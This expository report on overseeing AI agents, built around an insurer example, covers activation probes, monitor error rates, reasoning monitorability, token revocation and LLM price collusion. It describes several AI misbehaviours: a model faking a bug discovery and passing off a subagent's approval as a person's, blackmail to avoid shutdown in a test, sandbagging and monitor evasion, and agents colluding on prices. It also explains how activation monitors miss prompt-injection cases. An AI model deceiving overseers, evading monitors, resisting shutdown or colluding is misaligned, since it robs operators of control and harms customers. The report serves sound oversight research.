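Traces usually contain text but not activations, which take up a lot of space. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured between 4 and 41 megabytes for a single layer of a fairly small model. An operator that has the weights doesn't need to store activations, because it can run the saved text through the same model and compute them again, apart from small rounding differences. The randomness that makes reruns differ doesn't affect this, because the saved text already contains the tokens that the software picked.

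### How to build and use a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat as the baseline, needs only labelled examples and a standard statistical method. If the insurer ran the handwriting reader itself, it could build a probe for misread dates as follows:

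1. Collect a few thousand letters whose dates it knows, and label each one according to whether the reader got the date right.
2. Run the letters through the model and save the activations from one layer, often one near the middle.
3. Combine the activations for each letter into a single list of numbers, x, for example by averaging over all its tokens.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·x + b). This multiplies each number in x by a coefficient in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. The fitting method chooses w and b so that misread letters score high and the others score low. The model's own weights don't change.
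5. Use a separate set of letters to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misread dates but raises more false alarms.
6. Compute p for every new letter, and send those above the threshold to a person.

A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes did about as well as a separate language model that read the same text, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

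But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be what the operator intended. If most of the misread letters came from one old scanner, the probe might learn to detect the scanner rather than the misreading. A probe can also be used to check only for what it was trained on, so the insurer has to know what to look for.

### Finding features

Other methods find patterns in the activations without being given labels. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers then try to name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. One feature might be active on dates and another on requests to change a password. A language model often writes the names, so these also need checking.

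In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the bank Barclays used both techniques on agents. They studied two models with public weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step of a task, they converted the model's activations into features and gave these to two probes. One probe predicted whether the step needed a tool, and was right 75% of the time on GPT-OSS and 71% on Gemma. The other predicted whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk, and was right about 90% of the time on GPT-OSS and about 89% on Gemma.

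Probes using raw activations predicted better than probes using features. Tatsat and Shater still prefer features because an auditor can see which ones led to a warning, whereas a probe using raw activations gives only a score. They set the top features to zero and ran the probe again to check that those features matter. They acknowledge that this test shows what the probe relies on, not what caused the agent to call the tool.

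Their risk labels also make the task easier than it sounds. They assigned the labels largely by keyword, with looking something up counted as low risk and logging in or sending a message externally counted as high risk. An insurer's harness receives every tool call before carrying it out and could apply similar keywords to the call itself. It isn't clear how much the probe would add to that.

### The search for a planted objective

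*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is the best-known test of whether inspecting the inside of a model helps an auditor. The researchers taught a model that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to write answers that fit these biases and to hide this from users.

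Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

This is encouraging for premise 3, but four teams is a very small sample. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, which the fourth lacked, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with the weights alone. This matters to an insurer that downloads a model with public weights, because it usually doesn't get the training data.

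### Reading words from activations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this model again in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a new method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates activations into words the model is inclined to output, at that point or later.

The researchers built the lens for one layer by measuring how a small change in the activations at one token would change the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gave a matrix J. They read a list of activations h by multiplying it by J and putting the result through the model's own last step, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of words. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text, so the list reflects what the activations generally incline the model to say.

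In the model with the planted objective, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when the questions were unrelated to the objective. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. When Gurnee and colleagues applied an older method, the logit lens, to the first model at the same points, they found neither word. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, though, an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which words to look for.

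They also applied the lens to records of Anthropic's models working as agents. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before its own text contained any hint of deception. In another, the model had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as a person's. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud" while it wrote the message. A complete log would have shown that the approval came from a subagent, but someone would have had to check it.

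Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's internal activity as well as reading it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional situation in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The readout contained words such as "fictional", so they removed the activity linked to these and similar words and ran the situation again. The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was evidently one reason it had behaved well, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the change.

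### How monitors perform on agents

An insurer that wants to catch misconduct as it happens needs an alarm, and alarms have error rates. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, tested several on agents. In one test, an attacker planted instructions in material that the agent would read. After the agent received the material but before it did anything else, the alarm used the agent's activations to predict whether it would follow the instructions.

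One version did very well on the usual measure, scoring a random unsafe run higher than a random safe one 92% of the time. But with its threshold set to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The 92% comes from comparisons with all the safe runs, whereas the threshold depends on the few safe runs with the highest scores. If those score higher than almost every unsafe run, a threshold that limits false alarms will miss almost all the unsafe runs.

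A second version, which used activations from only the last token, caught 2 of the 38. When Gao allowed false alarms in 10% of cases, it caught 20, but the actual false alarm rate was 19%. A monitor that used only the text caught 22, with a false alarm rate of 20%.

Activations were more useful in two of Gao's other tests. A monitor using activations to predict whether a model would refuse a request caught 72% of refusals at the 5% setting, compared with 61% for one using text. In the other test, adding activations to the text raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64%. The results on planted instructions come from one small model and slightly fewer cases than Gao had planned, and Gao doesn't conclude that monitors using activations generally fail.

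Agents make false alarms harder to control because they work in many steps. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40,

or 40%. With 20 checks it is 64%. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using whole tasks instead of single steps, and it needs enough of them. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of harmless tasks will raise an alarm, it needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, by the same calculation that gave 299 test runs for a fault in 1% of cases. In one of his settings Gao had only 23, so he set no threshold at all.

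Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare. Suppose the insurer's agents handle 10,000 claims a day and in ten of them open a file they shouldn't. A monitor that catches 70% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other claims will produce seven real alarms and about 500 false ones.

Companies deal with this by checking in stages. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model judges the rest. The combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system, in which classifiers that need little compute screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

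Google has used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini. These are meant to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not misconduct by the model itself. Probes also have weaknesses that would matter for agents. An agent's text can be very long, and probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them. The redesigned probes did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

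OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the activation monitors that the company uses on its own agents, a system it expanded after those agents attacked Hugging Face. Classifiers check the activations at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. It didn't publish error rates with this description, so outsiders can't tell how much the system catches.

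### Whether anyone can read intent

Nobody has yet shown that they can reliably read a model's intentions from its activations. A probe can predict what an agent will do without detecting an intention. Gao points out that activations are computed from the text the model has received, so a probe that predicts an attack may be responding only to the planted instructions in that text.

The words the J-lens produces are also open to interpretation. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that some search results were fabricated, and when Sonnet 4.5 was reading the fictional blackmail situation. Someone who saw only the word couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving people or had noticed a deception.

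A readout without suspicious words doesn't prove that the model is behaving well either. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues write that they "do not claim that all strategic or misaligned cognition routes through" the part of the activations it reads. They think a model might carry out well-practised misconduct without using that part.

The insurer can test a probe for dates on letters whose dates it knows and count how often the probe is right. Testing a probe for intentions is much harder, because the right answers are known only for models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A method that works on those models may not work on one that began misbehaving without such training.

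### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to use than activations because anyone can read it. If the handwriting reader had written "the digit could be 3 or 8, so I'll assume 3", the insurer would immediately have a likely explanation. Agents sometimes write down a plan to break a rule before carrying it out. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said monitoring this text helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

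A model's reasoning doesn't have to mention everything that influences its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues said of hiring managers. But an agent's operator can delete a line of its reasoning, rerun the rest and see whether the answer changes.

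Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever it writes that it is going to cheat, it may learn to cheat without saying so. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to score the reasoning during training, but it has found that it accidentally scored the reasoning of several models. It saw no clear harm as a result.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, Astra could deliberately perform badly without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking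 text.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depend partly on the reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive fewer of them. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

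Future designs could make the text a model writes even less useful. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

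### Who can look

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access they can only send inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access they can also examine weights and activations and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. They call information about how the system was built, such as its training data and documentation, "outside-the-box" access. Clients get very different amounts of each:

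| Who is looking | Weights and activations | Written reasoning | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A client running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| A client renting a closed model | No | Perhaps a summary | No |
| A client of an opaque vendor | No | No | No |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has to keep trying examples. If the auditor also has the model's activations, and no classifier can predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers this way. An auditor with only black-box access also can't study the parts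 of a system separately, so the insurer can't tell whether the vendor's model misread a date or other software changed it afterwards.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for any audit, since they show how the actual system behaves and can be used regardless of its internals. These tests may be enough for misread dates, since the insurer mainly wants to know how often they happen, but are less likely to be enough for conduct that an agent conceals, as the fourth team's failure suggests.

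A client that rents a closed model depends on the developer to inspect it. OpenAI's classifiers may protect the insurer from some kinds of misconduct, but OpenAI decides what they detect and how sensitive they are, and it has no particular reason to build one for smudged dates. Developers could let a client's evaluators run their own analyses without copying the weights, but Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit this access unless the law requires them to grant it.

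A client can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model. Tatsat and Shater argue for this to companies that use agents. They are promoting their own method, but their work does show that a bank's staff can inspect a model without its developer's help. The insurer would need people with the right skills and could choose only among models whose weights are public.

That would let the insurer look inside only its own claims agent. The vendor may be unable to inspect its document agent, because it may be renting the model from an AI company. Looking inside one agent can also miss a fault in how several work together, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining each component separately doesn't explain the whole system. If the insurer inspected its claims agent to learn why it had refused the customer, it would find that the agent had compared 3 March with 5 March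 and correctly concluded that the policy hadn't started.

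## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

The insurer can try to keep the handwriting reader away from other letters even if it never learns why the reader got the date wrong. Premise 4 is that someone can halt an agent at once and revoke its permissions. But people use "revocation" for at least five different acts, and an operator can complete one of them without stopping the work.

| Act | What the insurer would do | What can continue |
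|---|---|---|
| End a process | Shut down the running copy of its claims agent | Requests the agent has already sent, and jobs it has scheduled on other systems |
| Cancel a task | Ask the vendor to stop work on one file | The work, if the vendor's agent can't or doesn't stop |
| Withdraw a credential | Make the token that opens its claim files invalid | Access through other tokens, or through services that don't know about the change |
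| Withdraw authority further down the chain | Cut off every agent that has access only because an earlier one did | Access by agents the insurer doesn't know about |
| Undo what was done | Reverse payments, correct refusals, get copies deleted | Effects that nobody can take back, such as a letter the customer has read |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the first three acts all succeed but the work isn't over. An agent makes a reservation with another company and leaves a message in a queue there. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process end. But the message is still in the queue, so the other company's software can still complete the reservation. If the reservation was for a customer's hire car, the insurer could still end up hiring the car after stopping its agent.

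Zhu and Wang's remedy includes a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. In a small test of their own software, a late action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one run that only stopped issuing new permissions. The late action failed in both runs that also had the barrier. The test shows how the barrier works, but not how often companies need one.

Even an operator that runs everything can have difficulty ending a process. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, the ready-made software that companies use to build agents. In all six, at least one kind of tool call could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. The framework stops waiting for the tool, but the tool keeps running, so a refund can go out after the operator's screen shows "cancelled". Some of the same frameworks stopped other kinds of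 tool calls cleanly, so better design can prevent this.

Khan considers a related fault in approvals more serious. Five of the frameworks let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five another action from the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that holds or refuses actions, adding about a millisecond to each. The gate works only if every action has to pass through it, which an in-house operator can arrange.

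### How access tokens work

An agent usually needs a credential to use another system. The most common kind is an access token, a piece of text that the agent's software sends with each request to show that it has permission. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a program called an authorisation server issues the token, which carries certain permissions and usually expires after a set time. The agent's software may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

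A service can check an agent's access token online by asking the authorisation server whether it is still valid. If someone has revoked the token, the agent's next request fails. A service can also check a token offline if the token contains its permissions, its expiry time and the server's digital signature. The service then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server. This is faster, but revoking the token changes neither of them, so the service will accept it until it expires unless somebody tells the service about the revocation.

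*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for client software to tell the authorisation server that it no longer needs a token. According to an early draft from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, revoking self-contained tokens can be burdensome because either each service has to contact the authorisation server on every request or the server has to notify all the services concerned. The draft's alternative is to issue short-lived access tokens, so that an operator can revoke the refresh token and wait for the current access token to expire.

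An operator who revokes an agent's access token may wrongly expect it to stop working immediately. According to *RFC 7009*, a documentation page for the open-source identity server AuthHero, the server answers a request to revoke an access token with a success code but does nothing, so the token keeps working until it expires. To end access, the operator has to revoke the refresh token or the login session, and even then any access token already issued works until it expires.

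### Passing on narrower permissions

When the claims agent passes a letter to another agent, it shouldn't pass on its own token, which may open many files. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* lets software that has received a token trade it at the authorisation server for one that is "more narrowly scoped for the downstream service". The document agent might get a token that only lets it read one file, for ten minutes. Some newer tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. Unlike revocation, narrow permissions limit the damage even before anyone notices a problem.

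They also leave the insurer with more tokens to track down. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". If a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to invalidate offline tokens that agents further down the chain already hold.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lists several possible remedies. Tokens could expire after about five minutes, or each could refer to the token it came from, so that a service can check the whole chain before accepting it. The OpenID Foundation also has a standard, the Shared Signals Framework, that lets companies notify each other of revocations almost immediately. But each company that accepts tokens from the chain has to implement these remedies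 for them to work on its systems.

The insurer would also need to know which tokens were derived from its own token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that an exchanged token can list the agents that acted earlier, but there are no common rules for preserving this list over several exchanges. They propose such rules in a draft that is not yet a standard.

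Cutting off everything further down the chain can also stop work that should continue. If the document agent works for both the insurer's motor and home departments, and the motor department withdraws its permission, the agent should keep its access to home claims. *VERA* (2026) shows that a simple method that cuts off every agent below the withdrawn permission can stop work that somebody else has authorised, and that one covering only a single company's agents can miss those run by others, such as the handwriting reader.

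When a vendor's agent pauses a task to ask for a credential, Ghumare advises the client to send it directly to that agent, because every agent in the chain can read a credential sent through the chain's messages. If the insurer sends it through the chain anyway, several companies may have a copy, so cancelling the task won't help much and the insurer has to invalidate the credential.

### What an A2A cancel request does

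A client that wants a vendor's agent to stop work on a particular file can send an A2A cancel request. Under version 1.0 of the A2A Project's specification, the remote server "will attempt to cancel the task, but success is not guaranteed". The server replies with the task's updated state, or with an error if the task has already completed, failed or been cancelled. The specification also allows for agents that don't support cancellation at the task's current stage. A vendor could therefore follow the protocol and still finish a job that its client wanted to stop.

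The client also has to know the task's number. By default, its request to start the work returns only when the task has ended or paused, so the number may arrive too late. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply, or use a function that lists the tasks the client is allowed to see. Ghumare notes that this function was new in version 1.0.

A successful reply to a cancel request doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the company's version of the request, says that if the agent supports cancelling, clients should expect no more updates about the task. An agent that kept working without sending updates would fit that description.

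The specification's account of the cancel request doesn't mention work that the remote agent has passed on. If the handwriting reader already has the letter, the document agent has to send it a separate cancel request, and the reader's operator may be unable to stop the work in time. The insurer can't send that request itself because it has neither the reader's address nor the task number.

### Counting exposed actions

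The value of a fast stop depends on how long the problem went unnoticed:

actions exposed = rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)

An action is exposed if the agent took it after something went wrong and before anyone stopped the agent. Many exposed actions may be harmless, but somebody has to check them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who is working | Rate | Time to detect | Time to revoke | Actions exposed |
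|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent whose token has to expire | 20 a minute | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2,400 + 1,200 = 3,600 |
| Agent whose token the operator can revoke | 20 a minute | 2 hours | 1 minute | 2,400 + 20 = 2,420 |
| Human contractor | 20 an hour | 16 working hours | 8 working hours | 320 + 160 = 480 |

Fast revocation prevents 1,180 actions, about a third of the total, but the agent has already taken 2,400 by the time anyone notices. If the operator noticed after ten minutes but still had to wait an hour for the token to expire, the total would be 1,400. With fast revocation as well, it would be 220. To keep the agent to no more actions than the contractor takes in three working days, the operator has to detect and stop it within 24 minutes.

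The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, which does as much work per hour as 60 contractors. Following the same wrong instruction for three days would affect 28,800 actions if all 60 contractors did it, but still only 480 if one did. An agent is therefore more dangerous than a human workforce when only one worker would make the mistake, but not when all of them would.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes credentials that expire after a set number of actions instead of a set time. With a limit of 50, an agent can take at most 50 more actions on that credential after the issuer decides to revoke it, however fast the agent works. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per time step. It took 6,000 unauthorised actions with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 500 when the issuer sent a revocation that took five steps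 to arrive, and 50 with the 50-action limit.

These results follow almost directly from the settings. The limit applies to each credential separately, so a chain of agents with one credential each can exceed it in total. It also doesn't prevent the 2,400 actions in the first two hours, because the issuer keeps renewing the credential until someone detects the problem. Detection can take far longer than two hours, as in OpenAI's Medicare breach, which went unnoticed for up to eight weeks.

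### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A theft of access tokens in 2025 gives real dates to compare with the invented ones. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat application that companies connect to other software, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections. They took data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August.

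Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). In an advisory the next day, it announced that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, as The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of victims at up to 700 customers, while BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* puts it at more than 700.

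Detection took 11 days, counting from the first known theft of customer data to the confirmation, and revocation took about one more day. This division is rough because Salesloft may have suspected something earlier. But most of the known thefts had happened by 18 August, so revoking the tokens within a minute of the confirmation would have prevented few of them.

The first revocation was also too narrow. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reported that the attackers used stolen tokens on 9 August to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection. Salesloft's later advisory nevertheless stated that the incident didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. On 29 August, Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that Google's researchers had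 found attacks on other connections and were advising customers to treat those connections' tokens as compromised too.

Several companies had to act to cut off the attackers' access. Wiz reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens and removed the application from AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace. Google revoked the affected Workspace tokens and disabled that connection. Customers also had to replace credentials for other services, such as Amazon's cloud, because the stolen records contained passwords and keys that still worked after Drift's tokens were revoked. They also had to find out what the attackers had taken, although the attackers had deleted their query jobs to avoid detection, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025).

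This was an attack on a software supplier by people with stolen tokens, and no AI agent misbehaved, so it isn't evidence of how often agents misuse their access. The attackers also tried to hide, which a faulty agent usually wouldn't. But a vendor whose agents work inside hundreds of clients' systems would need a similar collection of tokens, and these would be just as useful to a thief or a faulty agent. A client can revoke such tokens without waiting for the vendor, but it needs a reason to, and in this case many customers probably first heard of the problem from Salesloft or Google.

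### What a client can't stop at a vendor

The insurer can cut off the document agent from its own side at once, without the vendor's consent. It can stop sending letters, make its own systems reject the vendor's tokens, and ignore any results that still arrive.

The vendor and the handwriting reader may still have copies of every letter they received. If the insurer sent the letters as files, revoking tokens does not delete those copies. The insurer could instead keep the letters on its own server and give the vendor a token to open them one at a time. Revoking that token would then block access to letters nobody had opened yet, but would not delete copies the vendor had already made.

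Tasks that the vendor has passed on to others may also continue. In Zhu and Wang's system, a company can help prove that work has stopped only if its part of the chain provides reliable evidence, such as an answer to a status query, a confirmed block on further actions, an expiry date or a final receipt. If an opaque vendor supplies none of these, the system reports the result as "indeterminate", however much time has passed. The same caution makes sense for the insurer, because a vendor that has gone quiet may just be working slowly.

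The insurer must also decide what to do with results it already has. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks what should happen to results that agents derived from data before losing access to it. For the insurer, these include every date the handwriting reader supplied before the cut-off. The dates are still in the claims database and may keep causing refusals. To find them, the insurer needs records showing which dates came from that reader. Its own trace shows only that they came from the vendor, so it may have to recheck every date the vendor supplied.

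Changing an agent's permissions cannot reverse what other people may already have done in response to a decision. If the insurer approves a repair because of a wrong date, the garage may order parts and start work before anyone notices. The insurer can withdraw its approval, but the garage will probably still expect payment for what it has done. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it can later pay and apologise, but the customer may already have sold the damaged car.

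The insurer can reduce the problem by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If the 2,420 actions in the example were all payments and refusal letters, and the insurer held each one for four hours before sending it, it could still stop all of them when it found the fault after two hours. Human work often has this kind of delay built in, as the clothing orders did. The insurer would have to give up some of the agents' speed, and the delay has to be longer than the time it usually takes to notice a fault. Four hours would have been far too short in the Drift case.

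### Dismissing a human subcontractor

A client can usually stop sending work to a human subcontractor and disable their login on the first day, though it often has to give notice, perhaps 30 days, and may have to pay until the notice runs out. The login relies on the same kinds of credentials as an agent's, so withdrawing it can be as quick as the minute it takes to revoke an agent's token. In that case, the notice period costs the client money but doesn't allow the subcontractor many more actions. The eight working hours in the example would then be due to the client's slow procedure, not a limit on how fast anyone can stop a person.

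Agents have a clearer advantage when the client runs them itself. The insurer can shut down its claims agent in the middle of a task, keep the agent's records and start an earlier version. A typist can stop work immediately if her supervisor tells her to, but nobody can restore her to the way she worked last month. The insurer loses this advantage when a vendor runs the agent. It can stop using the document agent about as easily as it can stop using a claims-processing firm, but in either case it has to rely on the vendor or firm to delete the letters and to stop a subcontractor the insurer can't reach.

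An agent can be hard to replace when it does all of one kind of work. If the insurer suspends one of its 40 typists, it loses 2.5% of its typing capacity, but if it suspends a single document agent that reads every file, all the reading stops and the backlog grows quickly at 10,000 claims a day. Connecting another vendor's agent might take hours, compared with weeks to hire and train people, but the insurer should first test the new agent on a few hundred letters. An insurer that hasn't prepared a replacement may hesitate to stop a faulty agent, and each minute it waits adds 20 exposed actions at the rate in the example.

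## Whether agents collude, and in whose interest

Premise 5 is that agents have no pay, career or business of their own, so they have no private interests to collude over. If this is right, the insurer will less often need to use its power to stop agents. It can also let one agent check another without worrying that the two will cover for each other.

### Why people collude

The economist Jean Tirole gave the classic account in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor who watches the worker. Sometimes the job turns out to be easy, and the supervisor sees proof of it. If the supervisor reports this, the owner will expect more work for the same money. The worker gains if the supervisor claims to have seen nothing, and can offer the supervisor a share of that gain for doing so. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

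Suppose a typing firm charges the insurer $300 extra for difficult handwriting when the batch is easy to read. The firm would pay the insurer's inspector up to $300 to keep quiet. The insurer can prevent this by paying the inspector at least $300 for reporting the truth. Honest supervision therefore costs the client money even if nobody takes a bribe, and the cost rises with the amount the firm could overcharge. The Gujarat auditors were in the inspector's position until the experiment changed who paid them and rewarded them for accuracy.

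A checking agent has no use for $300, earns no wage, seeks no promotion and has no colleague of ten years to protect. The insurer can also start a fresh copy for every batch, so the two sides have no past favours to repay. If nothing else makes agents cover for each other, the insurer does not have to pay the reward, which is an advantage over human inspectors.

Rauba and colleagues, who doubt premise 5, accept that hidden information is harmless if agents report truthfully and share their principal's aims. But even an agent with no goals of its own could take part in something that harms the client. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. This usage is sensible for a client, because the loss is the same whether or not the agents intended it.

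### Prices that rise without an agreement

Suppose the insurer asks two vendors for a price per page, and each vendor lets an agent set its price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built a simple market of this kind. Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make, and a GPT-4 agent set each firm's price over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that the rival was a program.

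The competitive price in this market was 1.47, which both firms would charge if each chose its best price given the other's and the market lasted one round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 42 times, 21 times with each of two versions of the agents' instructions, and both versions led to prices above the competitive price. One version reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and prices under it averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The other instead repeated the importance of profit, and led to clearly higher prices that sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

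The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several rounds, and to a rise by raising them. This works like punishment and reward, and makes undercutting less attractive. Their written plans seldom mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 sentences that did were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. Counterfactual reruns like this can establish whether an agent's written plans affect what it does, and nobody could do the same experiment on a sales manager.

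Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The firms earned about 40% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. The effect therefore also occurs in a newer model.

Whether agents collude depends on the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents in a similar market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They call an agent "patient" if it is instructed to maximise profit over a long period.

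| Who sets the prices | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that looks only at immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
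| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents had different aims or different information. Adding a third seller raised prices, but collusion nearly disappeared with five. Using models of different sizes hardly reduced it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The insurer therefore can't assume that its two vendors will compete just because their models differ in size. It would do better to invite more bids and keep each vendor from seeing the others' prices.

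Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions where two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits often bid well below the item's value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of that value per round, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more auctions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided up a market, each specialising in certain goods, without communicating directly.

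All of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many real-world complications. Keppo and colleagues write that companies began using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. The nearest field evidence concerns older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, who found that such software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

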